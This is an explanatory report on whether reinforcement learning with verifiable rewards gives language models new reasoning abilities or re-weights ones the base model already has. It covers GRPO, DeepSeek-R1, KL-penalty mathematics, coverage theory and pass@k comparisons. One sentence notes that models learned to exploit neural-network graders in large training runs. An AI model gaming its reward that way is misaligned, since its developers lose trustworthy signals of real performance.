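# Does reinforcement learning teach language models new ways to reason, or make better use of old ones?

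## How reasoning models are trained, and what "new" could mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it answers and has been through a training stage that rewards correct answers. OpenAI announced an early one, o1, in September 2024, and the reward stage has since become a standard way to make general language models good at solving mathematics and programming problems. Researchers agree that it raises scores but disagree about what it adds. Some think it builds ways of reasoning the model did not have before, while others think the model learns to use reasoning it could already produce far more reliably. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the question as debated. The question is difficult partly because "new" can mean several things here, which are hard to distinguish without knowing what a training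 step does.

### From prediction to reward

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Engineers track progress by the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the true next token in text it has not seen. A lower loss means better predictions. The network after pretraining, before any reward training, is called the base model.

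Given some text, a base model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To generate an answer, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. This is called sampling, and because it is random, the same question can produce a different attempt each time. A temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, while greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most likely one. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any particular page of reasoning is very improbable, but its probability is almost never exactly zero.

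At first, people got these models to reason by asking them to. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the practice to the "think step by step" trick in a May 2022 paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. The text a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. It helps because the model bases each later token on the steps already written. This kind of prompting does not change the model's weights.

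The next step was to reward the working that led to correct answers. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first convincing results to an internal project in mid-2023. The public result was o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports average scores on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition, of 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o and 74% for o1 with a single attempt per problem. Accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, which is the computation used to answer a question after training.

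Two months later *Tülu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name now in common use, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes attempts, a program checks their final answers, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely.

### One training step

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes RLVR as predominantly running on a single algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without that network, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and values an attempt only against its peers, the other attempts at the same question. A step goes like this:

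1. Sample a group of $G$ attempts at one question from the current policy.
2. Check each final answer. A correct one gets reward $r = 1$ and a wrong one gets $r = 0$.
3. Normalise the rewards within the group, which gives each attempt an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. Update the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

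Suppose the question is how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, and the group has eight attempts. Six add the 33 multiples of 3 to the 19 multiples of 5 and answer 52. The other two also subtract the six multiples of 15, which that sum counts twice, and correctly answer 46. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets a push of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight pushes add up to zero.

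The size of the push depends on how rare success was in the group:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A lone success is reinforced most strongly, so a rare piece of reasoning can quickly become common. But when all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question in that step. The same happens when all eight succeed, though the model then has less left to learn. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of sixteen will contain no success about 85% of the time. Much of the argument over RLVR is about the case in the top row of that table.

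The reward also applies to an attempt as a whole. In the usual version, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so in the example the sentence about multiples of 15 and the attempt's opening words both get +1.73. An attempt that reached 46 through faulty reasoning would get the same reward as a sound one. It takes many groups to separate the tokens that are really associated with success from those that just happened to appear in successful attempts.

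Two mechanisms limit how much step 4 changes the policy. The first, clipping, uses the ratio between an attempt's probability under the policy being updated and its probability under the policy that generated it. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction the reward favors, the attempt's reward no longer contributes to the update. The second is a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, on the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the reference model's.

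### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

OpenAI did not publish its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025, and most later research on the question builds on that method or a similar one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, matters more here because DeepSeek applied reward training directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The prompt template specified only a reasoning process followed by an answer, each inside its own tags.

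Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. One reward was for accuracy. A rule compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and a compiler and test cases checked programs. A second reward, with equal weight, was for using the tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning, because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders in large runs. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the engineers replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer measured R1-Zero's distance from the original base model.

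Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt per problem. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The chains of thought grew much longer during training and came to include checking work and starting over. In one much-quoted example, called the "aha moment", an intermediate version of the model stops partway through its algebra.

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, therefore went through more stages:

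- fine-tuning (further training to imitate given texts) on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning;
- reward training as before, with an added reward for keeping to one language;
- a second fine-tuning, on the model's own best attempts mixed with non-reasoning material, some 800,000 samples by the count in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods;
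- a last round of reward training of 1,700 steps, which added learned judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 itself is poor evidence of what training on reward alone does, because its fine-tuning stages could also have supplied reasoning habits. Studies of the question mostly use the R1-Zero setup, which starts from a base model and trains it only on reward.

### Three senses of "new"

**"New" could mean an output that the base model does not produce within a stated number of samples.** The number is necessary because a language model gives almost any text some probability, so the claim that the base model could never have written something is nearly always false and irrelevant. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concede in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, with an astronomical number of samples, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would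 produce a correct solution. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. The set of problems a model solves at least once within k attempts is its coverage at k.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose the term "accessible support" for what a model can practically produce on a finite budget. They separate behaviour in the "tail", which is rare but appears in full with enough sampling, from behaviour behind a "barrier", which needs a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling does not complete. In their terms, making a tail behaviour common is elicitation, while creation means changing what the model can practically produce. They acknowledge that the dividing line depends on the model, the sampling method and the budget.

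**An internal computation the base model does not have.** Two models can write the same line of algebra even if one recalls a familiar pattern and the other carries out the operation. A trained model might also write things its base model never wrote by running the same computations in a different order. Identifying a new computation therefore requires measurements inside the network, because sampling cannot settle the question, however large k is.

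**"New" could mean a task the base model can do only with an impractical number of attempts.** OpenAI's announcement of o1 contains an example, although it compares two budgets for one model rather than a model before and after training. A version of o1 with extra programming practice entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and scored 213 points under contest rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. It could do gold-medal work, but only with many more attempts than the contest allowed and a judge to identify which ones passed. That limit matters to anyone who has to pay for the attempts or has no such judge.

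Whether an ability counts as new can depend on the sense of "new" even in a simple case, such as the one Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use to make their argument in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* A problem has five steps, and a base model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or about once in 410 attempts. Reward training then raises the success rate on each step to 70%, so the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or about once in six attempts.

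Whether the solution counts as new depends partly on how many times the base model is sampled. With 128 samples, the budget Wang and colleagues use to decide that a model lacks a capability, the base model would fail every time in about 73% of tests, so a tester would probably call the solution new. With 2,000 samples, it would succeed at least once in more than 99% of tests, and the solution would count as old. The internal computation need not be new, since the base model could already do every step. But the number of attempts needed falls sharply, from about 410 to six. Wang and colleagues describe RLVR as an amplifier at the level of the step and a creator at the level of the task. These numbers are only rough, because real steps are rarely independent, but even people who accepted all of them could disagree about whether RLVR teaches new ways to reason, depending on what they mean by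 "new".

### The positions

The new-behaviour view holds that RLVR, given enough training on suitable tasks, builds reasoning procedures that the base model did not have in usable form. The best argument for it is that the attempts in step 1 of the algorithm come from the current policy, which changes during training. A line of reasoning that the base model would produce once in a billion attempts earns no reward at the start. But training on easier problems can strengthen its parts until it appears once in a thousand attempts, and the reward can then reinforce it directly. On this argument, what the base model can sample does not limit what training can eventually reach. DeepSeek's practice of resetting the reference model is consistent with this view, as is the record of reinforcement learning in Go and Atari games, where programs found strategies that nobody had shown them.

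*DeepSeek-R1* is the founding statement of the view that reinforcement learning teaches models new ways to reason. It conjectures that human-written examples would only narrow the search, and it describes self-reflection and verification as emerging from reward. OpenAI wrote that through reinforcement learning, o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that prolonged training uncovers strategies the base model can't reach even with extensive sampling. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, argues that the new skills are compositions of old ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* defends a similar claim using a small model whose pretraining data the experimenters knew completely. Wang and colleagues also place themselves on this side.

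The re-weighting view holds that RLVR raises the probability of reasoning the base model could already produce, and adds none. Its best argument starts from the failed group. Reward can only select among attempts that the model has written, so without a correct attempt there is nothing to select. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, credits Davis and Recht (2025) with the formal version: if the base model cannot generate any correct answer, no algorithm of this family can make progress. Li and Liu add the mathematics of the KL penalty. If $p_0$ is the reference model and $R$ the reward, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

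$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

That is the old distribution with its rewarded parts scaled up. The scaling can be very large when β is small, so a large jump in accuracy is not evidence against re-weighting. But scaling cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

*DeepSeekMath* offered this reading of its own results in 2024, attributing the improvement to promoting correct responses already among the model's top candidates "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". Yue and colleagues made the fullest case a year later, using pass@k comparisons in which base models overtook their reward-trained versions once both had enough attempts. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) claims that reinforcement learning selects among strategies from earlier training and refines them, without producing entirely new behaviour.

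Re-weighting comes in two versions, which differ in what gets the extra weight. In the first, RLVR is amortised search. Sampling hundreds of attempts and checking each is a way to search for a good solution. RLVR does that search once, during training, so that the trained policy directly writes what the search would have found. Yue and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the benefit as more efficient sampling of paths the base model already contains. This version doesn't imply that the gain is small or superficial.

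The style account holds that the gain comes from a change in how the model writes, such as its opening words, length and pauses to check. If it is right, a simple intervention on the base model should recover much of the gain without training. Zhang and colleagues cite a different Wang and colleagues (2026) as finding that a short opening cue does this. Zhang and colleagues' own tests support the account only in part, because forcing the first word helped a good deal but later word choices contributed more.

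Some of these researchers agree more than their labels suggest. Krishnamurthy and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both describe reward training that sharpens skills the model already had, but Krishnamurthy's group calls this refinement and Wang's calls it new capability. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and expect that longer training or interaction with an environment might achieve what those methods have not. Li and Liu decline to credit or blame reinforcement learning itself. If a reward-trained model can do something it could not do before, they would look for the cause in whatever changed the attempts it learned from, such as search, tools, or feedback on intermediate steps.

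## Amortised search: how reward training stores the results of many attempts in the weights

A base model can produce better answers without any training if there is a way to check them. In best-of-N sampling, a program samples $N$ attempts at a question, checks each one, and keeps any that pass. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so a model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts. But the program has to generate all 100 attempts for every new question, and it needs a checker each time. Most questions don't come with one, though old competition problems have answer keys and some programs have tests.

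Amortised search avoids both drawbacks by making the attempts once, during training. A developer can run the search on a set of training questions, keep the attempts that pass, and train the model to write more like them. GRPO alternates between short searches and training. It samples a group of about sixteen attempts, updates the policy on them, and samples the next group from the updated policy.

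In an idealised case, one can calculate exactly how much search the weights absorb.

### The re-weighting formula

Consider a single question. Let $p_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of writing attempt $y$, let $R(y)$ be the reward for that attempt, and let $q$ be the new policy. The aim of training with a penalty for leaving the base model is to maximise

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

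The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the base model. Li and Liu's formula for the best policy, with its scaling constant written out, is

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is just the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $R(y) = \beta\log\frac{q^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $R$ in the objective cancels the $p_0$ terms and leaves

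$$J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{q^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $q$ and $q^*$, which is never negative and equals zero only when $q = q^*$. So $q^*$ is the unique best policy.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, work out the case that matters for RLVR, in which a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the base model succeeds with probability $c$, the new success rate is

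$$c' = \frac{c\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - c + c\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

The formula multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. When β is 0.2, the multiplier is $e^5$, or about 148. A 1% success rate means odds of 1 to 99, which become 148 to 99, or a success rate of about 60%. A one-in-a-million success rate rises to only about 148 in a million, or 0.015%.

| Base success rate | Success rate after re-weighting, β = 0.2 | Average attempts per success, before → after |
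|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 94% | 10 → 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 100 → 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 1,000 → 7.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 10,000 → 68 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 1,000,000 → 6,700 |

Re-weighting at this β lets the model reach 60% on the 1% problem in one attempt, whereas the base model would have to search through about 91 attempts with a checker. As solutions become very rare, the number of attempts the base model needs to match one re-weighted attempt approaches 148.

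The cutoff arises because the KL penalty grows as correct solutions get rarer. To put all its probability on correct attempts, the policy has to move a KL distance of $\log(1/c)$ from the base model. For the 1% problem, that distance is 4.6, which gives a penalty of 0.92 at this β, slightly less than the reward of 1. For the one-in-a-million problem, the distance is 13.8 and the penalty is about 2.8, nearly three times the reward, so the best policy leaves that problem mostly unsolved.

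As β shrinks towards zero, the penalty disappears and the optimum approaches the base distribution restricted to correct attempts. In this ideal case, reward training produces the same distribution as sampling from the base model and using a checker to discard the failures.

### Why the formula does not settle the matter

The formula fits the re-weighting view well. It multiplies the probability of every correct solution to a question by the same factor, so if one method was twice as common as another in the base model, it is still twice as common after training. Methods the base model used occasionally become routine, those it almost never used stay rare, and the formula cannot add a method the base model lacked.

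But the calculation assumes that the reference model stays fixed, that the policy can take any form, that each question has its own policy, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training departs from all of these assumptions. Wu and colleagues prove that exact re-weighting cannot lower expected pass@k for any k, because it never lowers the success rate on any question. Yet when they compared a model after prolonged reward training with the model it started from, giving both the same number of attempts at 3,404 questions, the trained model solved 48 that the starting model had not and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. A real update changes weights that all questions share, and it directly reinforces only the correct attempts that were sampled. So RLVR is at best approximately re-weighting, and its departures from the formula can make a model worse at some problems as well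 as better at others.

Any policy $q$ can be written as the base distribution $p_0$ multiplied by the weights $q(y)/p_0(y)$. The claim that training re-weights the base distribution therefore has content only if the weights depend on the reward alone, or if the solutions they scale up were already within practical reach of the base model. Re-weighting also doesn't always narrow the distribution. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. Multiplying the odds of the right answer by nine produces an even split, which is more varied. Multiplying them by nine again produces 90% right answers, which is less varied than the even split.

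A language model's probabilities are almost never zero, so in practice β determines how much the formula can raise a solution's probability. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the multiplier from 148 to about 485 million, and the model then produces the one-in-a-million solution 99.8% of the time.

The formula permits almost any policy when the penalty is weak, and developers often use a very small β or none. Yue and colleagues describe the penalty as optional in RLVR. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero, which, taken at face value, gives a multiplier with 435 digits. DeepSeek also reset the reference model, which compounds the effect. If β is 0.2 and the reference is reset each time training reaches its optimum, the probability of a one-in-a-million solution rises to 0.015% in the first round, 2.2% in the second and 77% in the third.

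Reward training is still limited by what the model discovers. The formula gives the best policy for a learner that knows the reward of every possible text, but in training a program checks only the attempts that the model has sampled. If the base model had a one-in-a-million chance of answering each question correctly, and the policy had not improved during training, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have contained about five successes. The argument from failed groups therefore supports the re-weighting view better than the formula does, though how strongly depends on how much the policy improves through easier questions.

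A trained model's success on a problem that the base model never solved is weaker evidence against the re-weighting view than it looks. By Wu and colleagues' calculation, a model that fails a question 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. Re-weighting alone, with β at 0.2, would lift a rate of 1 in 2,700 to about 5%.

### What the base model must already cover

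Several theoretical papers analyse how much probability the base model must give to good answers before training can find them. In these papers, "coverage" means this probability, not the number of problems solved.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that improves with no outside checker. The reward is the log-probability that the original model gives to an answer, so training "sharpens" the model towards the answers that were already most probable. This can help even though it adds no outside information, because computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer among all possible ones is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model. A model can therefore assign a good answer a higher probability than any other and still rarely produce it.

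The cost of extracting that answer depends on a coverage coefficient, which is the average over questions of one divided by the base model's probability of its own most likely answer:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the most likely answer has a probability of 1% on every question, the coefficient is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some families of models, the number of samples any sharpening method needs grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. This assumes the method can only draw answers from the base model and see their probabilities. They also prove that a simple method comes close to this limit. It samples many answers per question, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes on the answers it kept. This second result assumes that the model being trained can represent the distribution of the answers it imitates.

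Taken alone, these results would favour the re-weighting view, but Huang and colleagues also show that a reinforcement learning method with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers can need a number of samples that does not depend on the coverage coefficient. In one simple family of models, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of features the model uses under plain sampling, but only polynomially under the exploring method. This result requires considerably stronger assumptions. The best answer must beat every other answer by a fixed margin, the log-probabilities must stay within bounds, the family must have a structure that lets what is learned from one answer carry over to others, and the method must be able to look up the probability of any text, including texts it has not sampled. Standard GRPO has no such bonus, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning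 could do rather than what current training does.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish how many answers the learner has to check from how many it has to sample, which the other results treat as one quantity. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best penalised policy to its probability under the base model. It cannot exceed $e^{1/\beta}$. In the worked example with β at 0.2, it is about 60 for the 1% problem and 148 for the one-in-a-million problem.

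They find that poor coverage does not have to increase the number of checks, because a learner that explores deliberately can use a number that does not depend on the coefficient. But the number of samples must grow with the coefficient, up to a ceiling set by β, unless the learner checks a sizeable fraction of all possible answers. The proof uses a case where only one answer is rewarded and the base model seldom produces it. The learner can either search blindly through the policy's settings, which takes exponentially long when there are many of them, or keep sampling from the base model until the answer turns up. Poor coverage therefore makes learning slow in this setting, even though few checks are needed.

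The lower bound holds even for a learner that can sample from updated policies as well as from the base model. This doesn't rule out a changing policy reaching what the base model could not, because the construction has only one question and one hidden answer, with no easier questions from which to learn the parts. The bound also assumes a simplified setting in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, comparable to training just the last layer of a network, and the learner can access the model only by sampling from it.

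A learner that can work step by step can need far fewer attempts. Foster and colleagues define a second coefficient that compares the two policies one token or one stretch of reasoning at a time. The best policy may make each step at most twice as likely as the base model does, yet make the complete answer $2^H$ times as likely, where $H$ is the number of steps. In the earlier five-step problem, the base model takes about 3.3 attempts on average to get a step right, against about 410 to get the whole solution right. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose number of samples depends on the step-by-step coefficient instead of the whole-answer one. It assumes that the learner can restart from any partial answer and that the best policy has the same step-by-step form as the model. The result does not apply directly to GRPO in its usual form, which starts every attempt at the beginning and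 rewards it as a whole. Experiments on building solutions from parts test whether ordinary training gets a similar benefit in other ways.

All these results take the base model's coverage as given. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask where it comes from. They define a coverage profile, which is the probability that an answer drawn from the training data's distribution is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under that distribution:

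$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

A low value is good because it means few answers in the data are far too rare under the model. Suppose 10% of answers drawn from the data distribution are correct, and 1% are at least $N/10$ times rarer under the model than in the data. Then best-of-N sampling with on the order of $N$ attempts misses at most roughly 10% of what it could have achieved.

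Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. For GRPO, a reward-training method, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary". The re-weighting view depends on this second claim, about reward training, but the theorem covers only search.

The paper's main result is that next-token prediction produces good coverage as a by-product, and improves it faster than it lowers the loss over whole sequences. The pretraining loss is an average, so a few texts to which the model assigns very low probability can raise it sharply. The coverage profile only counts how many such texts there are, regardless of how low their probabilities are. The coverage guarantee therefore avoids the direct dependence on text length that can make loss-based guarantees useless for long answers. The theorem assumes that some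 model in the family matches the data distribution exactly, and that the data already contain good answers to the task with reasonable frequency. The second assumption is a strong one for this report's question, because it excludes tasks that nobody has written about.

A model's coverage can get worse while its loss improves. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the models' KL distance from the data distribution fell throughout training, but their coverage sometimes declined. For large $N$, the coverage profile predicted how often at least one of $N$ attempts would succeed better than KL distance did. A base model that predicts text better is therefore not always a better starting point for reward training.

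### Evidence that search moves into the weights

Huang and colleagues tested amortisation directly. In each of four pairings of a model with a benchmark, they sampled 50 answers to each question, kept the one to which the original model assigned the highest probability, and fine-tuned the model on the kept answers. They then compared the accuracy of single answers sampled from the tuned model with that of greedy decoding from the original. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, the relative gain in accuracy was 19% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, 12% on a set of logic questions, and only 2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. Mistral-7B gained about 9% on MATH, with wide variation between runs.

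So a model can learn to write in one attempt some of what it would otherwise need 50 attempts to find. The size of the gains is less informative, because Huang and colleagues chose pairings on which best-of-50 had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each run. The models had also been instruction-tuned, so they were not strictly base models. On the other hand, the method had no access to correct answers. With 50 samples, most pairings produced at least one correct answer to nearly every question, but selecting by the model's own probabilities found only some of them. RLVR uses a real checker during training, so it can identify more correct attempts to store in the weights.

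This method cannot in general store the work done in a chain of thought, because its steps depend on one another, unlike the 50 attempts, which a computer could run in parallel. Huang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that training cannot in general compress such a sequence of dependent steps into a direct answer. This fits R1-Zero, which needed fewer attempts per solved problem as training went on but wrote much longer ones.

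Board games give a cleaner measurement of the trade-off between training and search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The agents were modelled on DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jones found that agents trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation for search during play.

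AlphaZero amortises search explicitly. Its network learns to predict the moves that its search selects, and the next search starts from the improved network. The loop begins with random play and ends with play that no feasible search could have found using the original network. Amortised search can therefore produce new behaviour when repeated enough times, so one can accept it as the mechanism without accepting the re-weighting view. But an agent playing against itself wins about half its games at every skill level, so it always has successes to learn from, whereas a language model may have none on a problem that is far too hard for it.

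In *Stream of Search*, by Gandhi and colleagues (2024), a language model stored the search procedure in its weights as well as the results. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers ran simple search programs on many puzzles, wrote out everything the programs tried as text, including the wrong turns and backtracking, and trained the model from scratch on these transcripts. Its accuracy was 25% higher than that of a model trained only on optimal solutions. After further training to improve on its own attempts, the model solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original search programs could solve.

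Both sides can cite this result as evidence. The model learned to search by imitating text, which the re-weighting view says is the source of such habits, but later training helped it surpass the programs it had imitated. For an ordinary base model, the question is how much searching and backtracking its pretraining text contained.

If reward training mostly stores the results of search, then enough search with the base model should match the trained model. Karan and Du (2025) tried this with power sampling, which uses neither training nor a checker. It samples whole answers from the base distribution raised to a power, $p_0(y)^\alpha$, and rescaled to sum to one. This is the re-weighting formula with the model's own log-probability as the reward. Huang and colleagues show that the optimum is then $p_0(y)^{1+1/\beta}$, so a power of 4 corresponds to β = 1/3.

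Sampling from this distribution directly would require the probability of every possible answer. Power sampling approximates the distribution by repeatedly revising a draft. At each step, the program picks a point in the draft, rewrites everything after it and compares the two versions. It tends to keep the more probable version but sometimes accepts the less probable one, and after enough revisions the drafts follow the target distribution. Statisticians call this kind of procedure Markov chain Monte Carlo.

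Power sampling sharpens the distribution over whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each token separately. Suppose a base model has eleven possible answers to a question. Ten of them share an opening and have a probability of 6% each, while the eleventh opens differently and has a probability of 40%. Raising the probabilities of the two openings to the fourth power, then rescaling them to sum to 1, selects the shared opening 84% of the time, because its ten answers have a combined probability of 60%. Doing the same with whole answers selects the eleventh 99.5% of the time. Power sampling can thus avoid a likely opening when each answer that follows from it is unlikely.

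Zhang and colleagues describe Karan and Du's power sampling results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, as close to those of GRPO. Such results would strongly support amortised search, since power sampling gives the base model no new information. But Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect in their own test with three base models. Power sampling raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling, while reward training raised it by about 13. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain. For the one model whose coverage they report, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 MATH-500 problems at least once in eight runs, against 408 for ordinary sampling, so it didn't widen the range of problems solved either.

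Zhang and colleagues summarise two follow-ups from 2026 that further qualify the method's gains. Talwar and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling recovers most of those gains, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from drawing several answers and choosing well among them, and less from the revision. Yang and colleagues found that sharpening can reduce the accuracy of majority voting, which samples many answers and takes the most common one. The example with eleven answers shows one way this could happen. If the ten less likely answers are different routes to the correct result, that result has 60% of the probability before sharpening and will usually win a vote. After sharpening it has 0.5%, and the vote goes to the most probable answer, which is wrong.

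This weakness comes from using probability as a stand-in for correctness. Reward training avoids it because RLVR uses an answer key, which provides information that the base model's probabilities do not. The gap between power sampling and reward training therefore counts against the idea that RLVR only sharpens the base distribution, but it is much weaker evidence about whether RLVR stores the results of a checked search. Testing that requires giving the base model access to the checker too.

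## Counting what each model can solve: the pass@k tests

The pass@k test gives the base model and its RLVR-trained version k attempts at each problem and uses the same checker for both. If RLVR only makes existing solutions more common, the base model should catch up once k is large enough.

### How to estimate pass@k

Drawing exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy result, because a single lucky success turns a failure into a pass. Researchers can instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct attempts, and calculate how often a random selection of k from those n would contain at least one correct attempt:

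$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They then average over problems. The fraction is the share of selections that contain only wrong attempts. The formula comes from the OpenAI paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true value.

Suppose a model gets 2 of 512 attempts right. Its pass@1 is 2/512, or about 0.4%. Its pass@256 is the chance that a random 256 of those attempts include at least one correct one. The sample misses the first correct attempt with probability 256/512 and, if it does, misses the second with probability 255/511. It misses both about 25% of the time, so pass@256 is about 75%. Putting the observed rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give only 63%, and that formula underestimates pass@k on average.

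A model that almost never solves a problem in one attempt can get most of the credit for it at k = 256. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k on each curve, so the right-hand end of the curve depends only on whether each problem was solved at least once.

### What a crossing is supposed to show

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts, while the trained model always solves six of them and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 5%. Their pass@k curves cross at about 18 attempts, and at 100 attempts the base model scores 99% while the trained model still scores 60%. Training here made the model more reliable on six problems but unable to solve the other four.

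If training had taught the model to solve many additional problems, its curve should stay above the base model's at large k. A crossing is therefore evidence for the re-weighting view, but the curves show only the net change. A trained model that gained two problems and lost four would also finish below its base model. The test also doesn't compare methods, so two models can get credit for the same problem after solving it in different ways.

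### The crossings Yue and colleagues found

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (weights) and Llama-3.1-8B. Another group had already trained versions of these with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Yue's group sampled the base models and the trained versions at temperature 0.6, using the same prompt and no worked examples. They drew 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

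The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began nearly 30 points above their base models on AIME 2024 but also fell behind as k increased. Similar patterns appeared in programming and in geometry problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

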